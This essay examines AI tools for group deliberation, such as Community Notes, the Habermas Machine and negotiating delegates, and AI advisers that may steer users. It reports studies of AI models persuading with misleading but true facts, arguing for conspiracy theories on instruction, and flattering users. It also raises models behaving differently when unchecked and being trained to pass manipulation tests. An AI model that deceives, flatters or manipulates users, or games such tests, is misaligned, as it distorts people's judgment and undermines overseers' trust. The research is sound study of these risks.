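Better forecasts can help a farm family decide whether to lease out its water, but no family can decide alone how much water the river's users should leave in the reservoirs. Thousands of people with different interests have to find an amount they can all accept, and most of them will never meet. Some tools collect their views and pick out proposals that people on several sides support. Others draft the proposals or do the bargaining.

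In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt suggested making advanced AI more likely to be friendly by connecting it to what they call the Global Brain, meaning people, computers, databases and the networks that join them. Many people at once could then teach the AI right and wrong, for instance by reacting to characters it controlled in online games. Websites could also gather people's views about what its goals should be. They mention a small precedent from 2007, when the New Zealand Police invited the public to help draft a new policing law on a wiki before it went to parliament.

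Their other suggestion was to bring people who disagree into long conversations. They thought the internet did the opposite, because people online gather with others who share their interests, exchange very short messages and get search results that suit their existing views. Their model was a method that helped end apartheid peacefully in South Africa, in which opponents work through possible futures together in great detail. Talking about concrete situations builds trust and sometimes produces ideas that neither side had.

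The result is a coherent blended volition, in which both sides must recognise enough of their own views. A blend is different from an average. Suppose the city wants 100,000 acre-feet of water a year from the farms and the farms want to send none. The average is 50,000 every year, which might bankrupt the farms and still leave the city short in a drought. A blend might leave the farms all their water in normal years and send most of it to the city in dry ones, in return for a payment that keeps the farms going.

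In Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), software works out what people would agree on. Goertzel and Pitt want people to work this out together, with an AI facilitating at most. One option is the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts send in their views, a facilitator summarises them, and the experts respond in further rounds. An AI could facilitate this for far more experts than a person could. Goertzel and Pitt correctly expected such tools to be much easier to build than CEV. By 2026, millions of people had seen the results of one.

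### Support from both sides

A facilitator with thousands of suggestions needs a way to choose which to put forward. Bridging ranks them by the support they get from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, on the social network X. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if people with different outlooks find it helpful.

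Suppose that 80 percent of raters are on one side of a political divide and 20 percent are on the other, and that they give two notes these average ratings:

| | Larger side | Smaller side | Plain average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

A plain average favours note A, because the larger side outvotes the smaller one. Ranking notes by the lower of the two sides' figures favours note B. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls the second rule max-min agreement and considers it perhaps the simplest form of bridging. To use it, the organisers have to know which group each person belongs to.

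Community Notes works out the sides from the ratings themselves. Its model predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n,$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline for all ratings, $i_u$ is how lenient the rater is, $i_n$ is the quality of the note, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The last term is positive when the two viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The software chooses the numbers that best fit all the ratings on the site.

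In the example, give the larger side a viewpoint of $+1$ and the smaller side $-1$, and suppose that baseline and leniency together contribute 0.2 for everyone. Note A's ratings then require

$$0.2 + i_A + f_A = 0.9 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.2 + i_A - f_A = 0.1,$$

so its quality is 0.3 and its viewpoint is 0.4. Note B has a quality of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0. To appear on X, a note needs a quality of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and it has to pass some further checks. Note B qualifies and note A does not. The size of the majority no longer matters here, because the model puts A's popularity down to raters who share its viewpoint.

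The real model is more cautious than this. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that it treats every note as if it had already received about nine neutral ratings that add nothing to its quality. If the ratings after $k$ votes point to a quality of $\bar{r}$, the model gives the note only

$$i_n = \bar{r}\,\frac{k}{k + 8.97}.$$

Note B, with $\bar{r} = 0.5$, would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. This requirement keeps X from showing a note just because a few of its writer's friends liked it, but it also holds back good notes on posts that few raters see. A rating only slightly more favourable than the model expected can even lower a note's score, because each rating raises the total needed to keep the same score.

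The model also places everyone on a single scale. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones. If a river authority used the same method and the main divide was between farms and cities, a plan that both liked would score well even if it ruined the fishing towns.

### What the notes achieve

People share a post much less once it has a community note. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 received a note. It compared each post that received one with a weighted mix of posts without notes that had spread in the same way until the note appeared. After that point, reposts were 46.1 percent lower than the comparison predicted and likes 44.1 percent lower. Over a post's whole life,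 however, reposts fell by only 11.6 percent, which implies that about three-quarters of reposts happened before the note appeared.

Other estimates differ. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) estimates that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent, but finds that they may come too late for the most viral stage. A separate analysis by the same researchers, cited in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), found no effect on engagement with misinformation. These findings can all be true if notes slow the posts they are attached to but reach too few misleading posts in time to change total engagement.

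X shows only 9 percent of the notes that people propose, on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte. Laprevotte suggests also showing a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X showed in the past. When Laprevotte replayed 857,256 notes, this rule accepted 35,945 that X had not shown. Randomly chosen raters liked these extra notes less than X's notes overall, but about as much as the notes that X showed and the rule would have missed. When both methods accepted a note, the rule typically did so about an hour sooner.

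The new rule's speed made it easier for coordinated accounts to get notes shown. In Laprevotte's tests, five established accounts could get 17.7 percent of their chosen notes shown, up from 4.0 percent. The rule also made notes harder to suppress, with a single account able to block 5.6 percent of its targets, down from 24.4 percent. Any group that decides by bridging faces a similar trade-off, because waiting for more people makes false agreement harder to arrange but delays real agreement.

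AI now writes many of the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and AI systems should both write notes while only people rate them, and X allowed the first AI writer in September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system, report that a single AI writer of their own produced 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026. It used only 22 percent of the ratings, partly because it deletes notes that are doing badly. The number of notes shown each day has grown 86 percent since AI writers arrived. People are still useful as writers, since 30 percent of the posts with a note shown had no AI-proposed note.

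The AI notes also seem good. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average, with the largest advantage in the centre. Yet X showed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

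This division of labour is encouraging for decision amplification. An AI does the research and drafting, where speed matters most, and a large group of people decides what everyone sees. But the decision is narrow, because raters can only accept or reject a few sentences about somebody else's post.

### A machine that drafts common ground

A group that has to agree on a policy needs to change proposals as well as rate them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built an AI mediator for this at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

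About five people discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The software then uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election, with a rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. The members rank the best drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The software uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the members rank those, then choose between the original winner and the top revision. The process takes about 15 minutes.

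To compare the machine with people, the researchers set up 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator, with a generous bonus for writing the statement the others liked most. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent, a modest lead over people who had some training but were not professional mediators. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They also ranked revisions higher when the machine had seen their critiques than when it had not.

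Participants' views also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of the question, and it grew by about eight percentage points on average. When one member of a five-person group switches from the minority to the majority, the gap grows by 40 points, so the average change amounts to one such switch in every five discussions. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no change. Groups that preferred the human mediator's statement also converged, which suggests that the benefit comes from mediation in general and that the machine's main advantages are speed and cost.

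Minorities made up 29 percent of the people in groups that disagreed. The machine's first statements gave their opinions a proportionate weight of 29 percent, and its revised statements gave them 36 percent. But opinion shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Most of the 5,734 participants were people in the UK who had signed up to an online research site. (*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) wrongly describes all of them as representative.) The researchers then repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to match the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement rose by a similar amount. Support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit stayed the same. The replication is useful, but the same team ran it with the same system, and there seems to have been no independent replication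 by late 2026.

### Whole futures and private bargains

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) hope to use such methods on a much larger scale. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, they want governments, companies and powerful AI systems to follow what they call the will of humanity. They define this as every person's considered preferences about every possible future, and represent it as an enormous table with a row for each person. Deliberative technology, meaning tools that help people discuss a question and record what they conclude, would fill in as much of the table as possible. The paper notes that large institutions already use such tools.

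Konya and colleagues acknowledge that some rule has to turn a table of preferences into a decision, but they take no firm position on which. The choice can change the result, as in the small table formed by notes A and B, where the plain average and max-min agreement give different winners. City councillors using such a table can argue about the rule and answer to voters for the result, but if an autonomous AI uses it, someone has to fix the rule in advance, and the table becomes another value target. Since nobody can ask eight billion people about every possible future, software would also have to guess most of the entries.

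Negotiation needs much less information, because the parties only have to consider the deals in front of them. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how to automate negotiation. Each party has an AI delegate that reads the relevant documents, asks about anything it is unsure of, and checks with its owner when something important comes up. The delegates talk through a neutral, confidential mediator like the one in the Colorado example. Each then brings its owner a proposed deal and explains why it would be hard to get a better one.

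People may still lie to the mediator. Suppose the farmers would sell water for 100 dollars an acre-foot or more, the city would pay up to 200, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the two figures they report. If both are honest, the price is 150 and each side gains 50. If the farmers claim to need 160, the price rises to 180 and they gain 80. But if the city also bluffs and says it can pay only 140, there is no deal and neither side gains anything. Forethought concedes that impossibility theorems rule out a complete solution unless the parties are willing to give up many good deals. Designers can try to make lying rarely worthwhile, or make it hard to tell when it would be.

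Forethought thinks people could begin now with small matters, such as office temperature. High-stakes negotiations would need better security than anyone can provide today, and delegates that serve their owners' real interests instead of flattering them. Forethought also warns that secret negotiation would help people who should not be cooperating. Companies could use it to fix prices, AI developers could collude against everyone else, and a small group could plan a coup. A river agreement that citizens have to approve in public is much harder to abuse this way than one that only the negotiators see.

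### Bland or mistaken agreement

Bridging rewards statements that nobody minds. "The river matters to all of us" might score 0.95 with both farms and cities, much higher than any plan that names who will give up water. A group can avoid this by ranking only proposals that specify the cuts. Community Notes has a similar safeguard, because a note has to add something useful to a particular post. The Habermas Machine has no such requirement, but outside judges rated its statements as clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators, so their appeal did not come just from being vague.

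A deeper worry is that training a machine to win approval makes agreement the purpose of discussion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the critic Volpe's argument that this conflicts with Habermas's own theory, in which deliberation need not aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement would be valuable on the Colorado River, where a clear account of what the states still dispute could save months. But designers would have to check that members endorsed it because it was accurate and not just because they were tired of arguing.

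People can also agree on something false. If farms and cities all assume that wet years will return, they will all support a plan that promises everyone a full water supply. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and its online assembly left out the stage in which a citizens' assembly normally hears from experts. Good forecasts matter most here, provided people see them before writing down their opinions.

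Sometimes only one side is mistaken. Note A could be entirely correct and still get a rating of 0.1 because the smaller side dislikes it, and bridging would then keep it hidden. Miller and colleagues cite research in which 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. This is good evidence about the notes people see, but it doesn't show how many accurate notes stayed hidden because one side rejected them.

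### Who takes part and who listens

People choose whether to join these exercises, and those who refuse may differ from those who accept. Suppose an organiser invites equal numbers of farmers and city residents, and 20 percent of the farmers and 60 percent of the city residents accept. Farmers then make up only a quarter of the panel. The organiser can invite more farmers to correct the numbers, but the ones who come may still be more trusting or have more free time than most farmers.

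Using AI to run a discussion may make the panel less representative. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a discussion if an AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A panel without such people will tend to make an AI's proposals look more acceptable than they are. An organiser could offer a human facilitator as an alternative and compare the results.

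Participants in the Habermas Machine also never talk to each other directly, which is why *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls it a very controlled form of deliberation. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a critic argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life, and Tessler and colleagues agree that private mediation misses the chance to build such relationships. They matter to the users of a river, who will have to deal with each other for decades. The South African method that Goertzel and Pitt admired depended on opponents getting to know one another.

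The people in charge may also ignore the result. The discussions about prisons and the voting age were not binding. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where public views did change policy. Critics in the United States thought the system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair, and after 20 years and many rounds of consultation, patients, experts and advocates had helped to produce a new formula that weighs ten factors. A tool can shorten the rounds, but it can't make an official act on what people say. Community Notes avoids this problem because X has agreed in advance to display any note that passes. A river authority could similarly promise a formal vote on any plan with enough support on every side.

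### Predicting the committee

If an AI could predict what a committee would decide, holding the meeting might seem pointless. The AI could predict how members would react to each proposal, revise the proposal until they would approve it, and then act. This would save time and effort, and it might be safer in one way, because nobody can bribe or mislead a simulated committee.

Existing tools already do part of this. The Habermas Machine predicts how each member will vote before they see anything, and Tessler and colleagues found that this simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement than any other part of the system. The AI writer on X goes further. In June 2026 it drafted notes for 76,787 posts in its largest category but submitted notes on only 8,981 of them, mostly because other models predicted that raters would not find the rest helpful. It can also delete a note after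 just three ratings. *Habermolt* (2026) hands the discussion to AI representatives, on the grounds that human attention limits systems in which people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

One reply is that somebody has to check the predictions against real people's answers. Suppose an authority compares the AI with a real committee on 100 randomly chosen decisions and finds no disagreement. The true rate of disagreement could still be about 3 percent, so an AI that made 10,000 decisions a year might get 300 wrong. The mistakes would probably cluster in new situations, where the AI has least to learn from and the stakes may be highest. The AI might also behave differently when it isn't being checked. But this reply only justifies consulting people on a sample of decisions, and it gets weaker as the predictions improve.

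Another reply is that even perfect predictions of people's decisions lack the legitimacy of the decisions themselves. A court would not enforce an unsigned lease just because software had correctly predicted that the farmer would sign it. Signing creates an obligation, and a vote does something similar for a group. People who lose a vote often accept the result because they had a say and can try to win the next one. They have much less reason to accept a calculation they can't inspect, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what the models produce.

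People also change their minds when they deliberate. In the first set of groups that used the Habermas Machine, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. A prediction based on their opening opinions would have missed this change. A more capable AI could try to simulate the discussion too, but the outcome can depend on who speaks first or which example someone happens to think of. Suppose the AI simulates a river committee's discussion 1,000 times, and the committee approves a plan in 600 simulations and rejects it in 400. Somebody then has to decide whether 60 percent is enough, or which version of the discussion was the fairest. A real committee makes one decision, and its members can be asked to explain it and can reopen it next year.

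Goertzel and Pitt imagined that an AI could settle routine questions from profiles of people's beliefs, as long as anyone could step in, and would start a deeper discussion when an issue was contentious. That is reasonable for small decisions that are easy to reverse. For larger ones, prediction is most useful for choosing which drafts to show people. This still gives the AI power, because nobody can vote for a plan it discarded. If a river authority used an AI to narrow 500 plans down to five, it could add a few randomly chosen rejected plans to the ballot. If voters often preferred those, the authority would know that the AI was predicting their preferences badly.

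## Can AI advisers inform people without steering them or weakening their judgment?

An adviser that narrows many facts to one page has some power over its reader, just as an AI that narrows 500 river plans to five has some power over the vote. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a resident deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. Suppose that 40 facts bear on the decision, 20 for the development and 20 against, and the resident has time to read five. The adviser can write 658,008 different briefings, of which 15,504 contain only facts against the development. Even five facts drawn at random will include more from one side than the other, because five is odd.

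An adviser therefore can't inform the resident without influencing them. Its designers need a standard for which influence is acceptable.

### Three standards for acceptable influence

The simplest standard lets an adviser say anything true. It forbids calling the site degraded scrubland when endangered species live there, but it allows all 15,504 one-sided briefings. Suppose that each fact, taken alone, should double or halve the odds that the development would do more harm than good, and that all 40 facts together leave the odds even. A briefing of five facts against the development raises the odds to $2^5 = 32$ to 1. A resident who takes it for a fair sample becomes 97 percent sure that the development would do more harm than good, without having read anything false.

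In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the theory. Average belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, but by 4.6 points when they also told the AI to use only accurate arguments. Part of the difference came from conversations in which the AI, under this instruction, didn't argue for the theory at all. When it did, it was still about two-thirds as persuasive, because it picked suggestive facts and left out their context, which researchers call paltering.

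Under another standard, an adviser's influence is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. In this case, the resident would have to still approve of it after reading all 40 facts and learning how the adviser chose five. This standard rules out the one-sided briefing and, unlike a rule about truth, also covers influence on values. Suppose the resident knows what lives in the forest, but comes away from a long conversation with the adviser believing that jobs should always come before wildlife. That counts as steering if the new view doesn't fit the resident's deeper values. Otherwise, it is an ordinary change of mind.

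But somebody has to predict what the resident would think on reflection, and an adviser that does this is applying a small version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Asking the resident later doesn't fully solve the problem, because the adviser may have changed the person who answers. Sharma and colleagues looked at real conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and found that most of those users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

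A third standard requires only that the resident can still choose otherwise. They must be able to support the development, ask someone else or change their mind next week. An outsider can check much of this without knowing the resident's values, and the standard rules out threats and invented deadlines. But it permits the one-sided briefing, which leaves every option open. It also permits an AI to misstate a busy resident's view when drafting a public comment for them, since the resident could have written their own. A stricter version, based on how likely people are to choose otherwise, would rule out good advice. If an adviser accurately reports that the site is full of toxic waste, hardly anyone will still want homes there.

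None of these standards is enough alone, but designers can test for some kinds of steering without settling on one. Suppose the housing developer pays for the adviser, and the resident would have read a different five facts if a conservation group had paid. Then something other than the resident's question influenced which facts were included. The same is true if the briefing changes with the resident's existing opinion. Comparing briefings in this way detects advice that favours whoever pays or the resident's existing opinion, and nobody has to work out what is good for the resident. It can't identify the best five facts, and it would miss a bias that stays the same in every briefing.

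### How far AI can move opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI persuades people when instructed to. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK each rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

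The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of claims. Models told to give facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. That is somewhat reassuring about personal data, but these models knew little more than a person's opinion, politics and demographic details, far less than an adviser that has read someone's email for years would know.

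Persuasive models were also less accurate. When GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. Those conversations each contained about 22 checkable claims, of which six or seven (30 percent) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than six, of which about one (16 percent) was inaccurate.

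The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an honest adviser, since honesty may reduce its influence very little. It also means that inaccuracy did little to make listeners harder to persuade.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion, relative to a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

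| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

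Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a conversation that sways someone for only a week can still determine how they vote or whether they sign something, and people return to an adviser repeatedly.

Measuring opinions can also miss changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports separate experiments in which AI increased the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. It found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. An adviser could therefore pass a test based on opinion surveys and still have a large effect on what people do.

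### Dialogue that corrects false beliefs

The same ability can make people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory explain it to GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence that addressed their particular reasons for believing it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later.

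The study needed a correction, but its finding looks sound. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Costello and colleagues found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, they released corrected data, in which the main analyses covered 2,044 believers and showed the same reduction of about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

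AI dialogue also helped while a story was still developing. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Those who talked to an AI about their conspiracy theory ended up believing it less, by about 0.4 standard deviations, than those who read a fact sheet or talked to an AI about something else.

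But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found no general advantage for the truth. When GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory, belief fell by 12.9 points, about as much as it had risen when the AI argued for one and was free to lie. People thought the AI that misled them had better arguments and was more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. (One difference did favour the truth. In mock social media posts, people moved away from conspiracy theories after hearing the case against them much more than they moved towards them after hearing the case for.)

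### Flattery

An adviser can distort someone's judgment simply by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models, on average, told them they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases. Across a wider range of requests, AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, according to the version of the paper published in *Science* in 2026.

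Cheng and colleagues asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI, which was a flattering model for half of them and a non-flattering one for the rest. Those with the flattering model rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than the others, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The flattering model mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. Even so, participants rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

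The participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The ratings are still a serious problem, because developers train their models on user feedback.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for such effects in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the severity of three risks in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

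| Risk | In the forest example | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted picture of reality | The resident comes to think the forest is scrubland | The AI confirms a delusion or fabricates information |
| Distorted value judgment | The resident lets the AI decide whether homes matter more than wildlife | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| Distorted action | The resident submits an AI-written comment that misstates their view | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

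Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk to someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. The rate of moderate or severe cases varied by subject, from less than 1 percent for software development to about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle. AI flattery was a more common cause than invented facts. In some conversations, Claude told users that they really were the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

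These ratings describe potential harm, but the researchers also found signs that users had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people don't always come back to tell a chatbot they regret taking its advice.

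The classification is rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and a Claude model graded conversations with Claude. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so other researchers can apply the same classification to other companies' models.

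In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. User ratings can therefore help identify advice people come to regret, but they are little use for finding false beliefs people still hold.

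### Losing a skill

People may also lose abilities they stop using. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. It covered only examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of these examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

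The AI may not have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Doctors may have missed more because the extra work tired them. The patients may also have differed between the two periods.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

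| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from before to after in either group. But the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. For experienced doctors, the result is compatible with any figure from about 23 percent, which would be a fall, to about 31 percent, which would be a rise. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

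Even if the Polish result is right, it isn't by itself a reason to switch the AI off. Suppose AI raises doctors' detection rate by 5 percentage points when they use it, but relying on it lowers their rate by 6 points when they don't. Patients as a group still gain unless doctors do more than about 45 percent of examinations without it. Sharma and colleagues similarly don't count the loss of navigation by the stars as disempowering for someone who has GPS. They count a loss as disempowering when people need the skill to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. For someone with an AI adviser, one such skill is recognizing when the adviser is wrong.

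One way to protect that skill is to make people think first. Before the resident sees any facts about the forest, the adviser could ask which way they lean and what would change their mind. The resident would then notice if the adviser had moved them, although writing down an opinion might make them more stubborn. A gentler version slows the adviser down. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that long, instant replies may leave people less time to think of objections, and when they held the AI to human speed and length, it was about 4 points less persuasive. But its replies were shorter as well as slower, so the experiment can't show that time to think made the difference. If people had merely been too rushed to object, the AI's influence should have faded faster than the human persuaders' did, and it didn't.

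### Three safeguards

Competing advisers could expose what a single adviser leaves out. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues followed each misleading conversation with another in which an AI corrected the false claims. With the standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately, and participants learned that the first AI had deceived them, whereas real rivals would each accuse the other of misleading the resident.

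Competition also works only if the contest is fair. If each side shows the resident its five best facts, the odds return to even, which is right when there are 20 facts on each side. If the poorer side can present only two, the odds are $2^5/2^2 = 8$ to 1 in the richer side's favor. If there were 30 facts against the development and 10 for it, presenting five from each side would make a lopsided case look balanced. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that when both sides use the best AI, power may shift to the companies that supply it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

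Published tests for manipulation would help people choose an adviser, because models differ in how readily they mislead people. Costello and colleagues told four models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 points, because it usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. All four models are now old, but the result shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse.

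A good test would have to check more than whether each claim is accurate, since paltering misleads people with true claims. Testers might ask an adviser about the forest 100 times, half the time posing as someone who leans towards the development and half as someone who leans against it. If 70 percent of the facts it gives supporters favour the development, but only 30 percent of those it gives opponents do, it is telling people what they want to hear. Testers would also need to repeat the test for every new version. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 made it 3.5 points more persuasive and cut its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points. Developers could also train a model to pass the test without improving its ordinary advice.

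The remaining safeguard is to make advisers answerable to their users, by letting users pay for them, replace them and sue over bad advice. This would deal with an adviser that secretly works for the housing developer, but it could make flattery worse, because people who can easily switch may choose the adviser that agrees with them. Users could instead judge an adviser later, for instance by rating it a year after the decision, when they know more about how things turned out. That would help with choices people regret, but not with false beliefs they never discover, which somebody other than the user would have to check.

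Doctors are in a similar position. As Sharma and colleagues note, a doctor controls a patient's medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own illness, and the profession responds with long ethical training and rules about respecting the patient's choices. A law could impose comparable duties on companies that sell AI advisers, but a court would then need a way to tell steering from informing, so the problem of choosing a standard would remain.

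### Is this an easier alignment problem?

Building a trustworthy adviser is itself an alignment problem, because its designers have to decide what good advice is, train the AI to give it, and check whether they succeeded. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such an adviser. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and found that selecting the answers the model scored highest didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common.

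This problem is in several ways easier than giving a powerful agent the right goal. An adviser on the forest can leave questions of value to its user, as the adviser that showed Ann the flood records did. The user can replace it if it turns out to be biased, and testers can ask it the same question thousands of times before anyone relies on it.

Advising is harder in another way because its mistakes are less visible. Everyone can see when an agent has cleared the wrong forest, but a resident misled by an adviser may feel well informed and recommend it to a friend. The adviser's mistakes also influence the people whose feedback is supposed to correct it.

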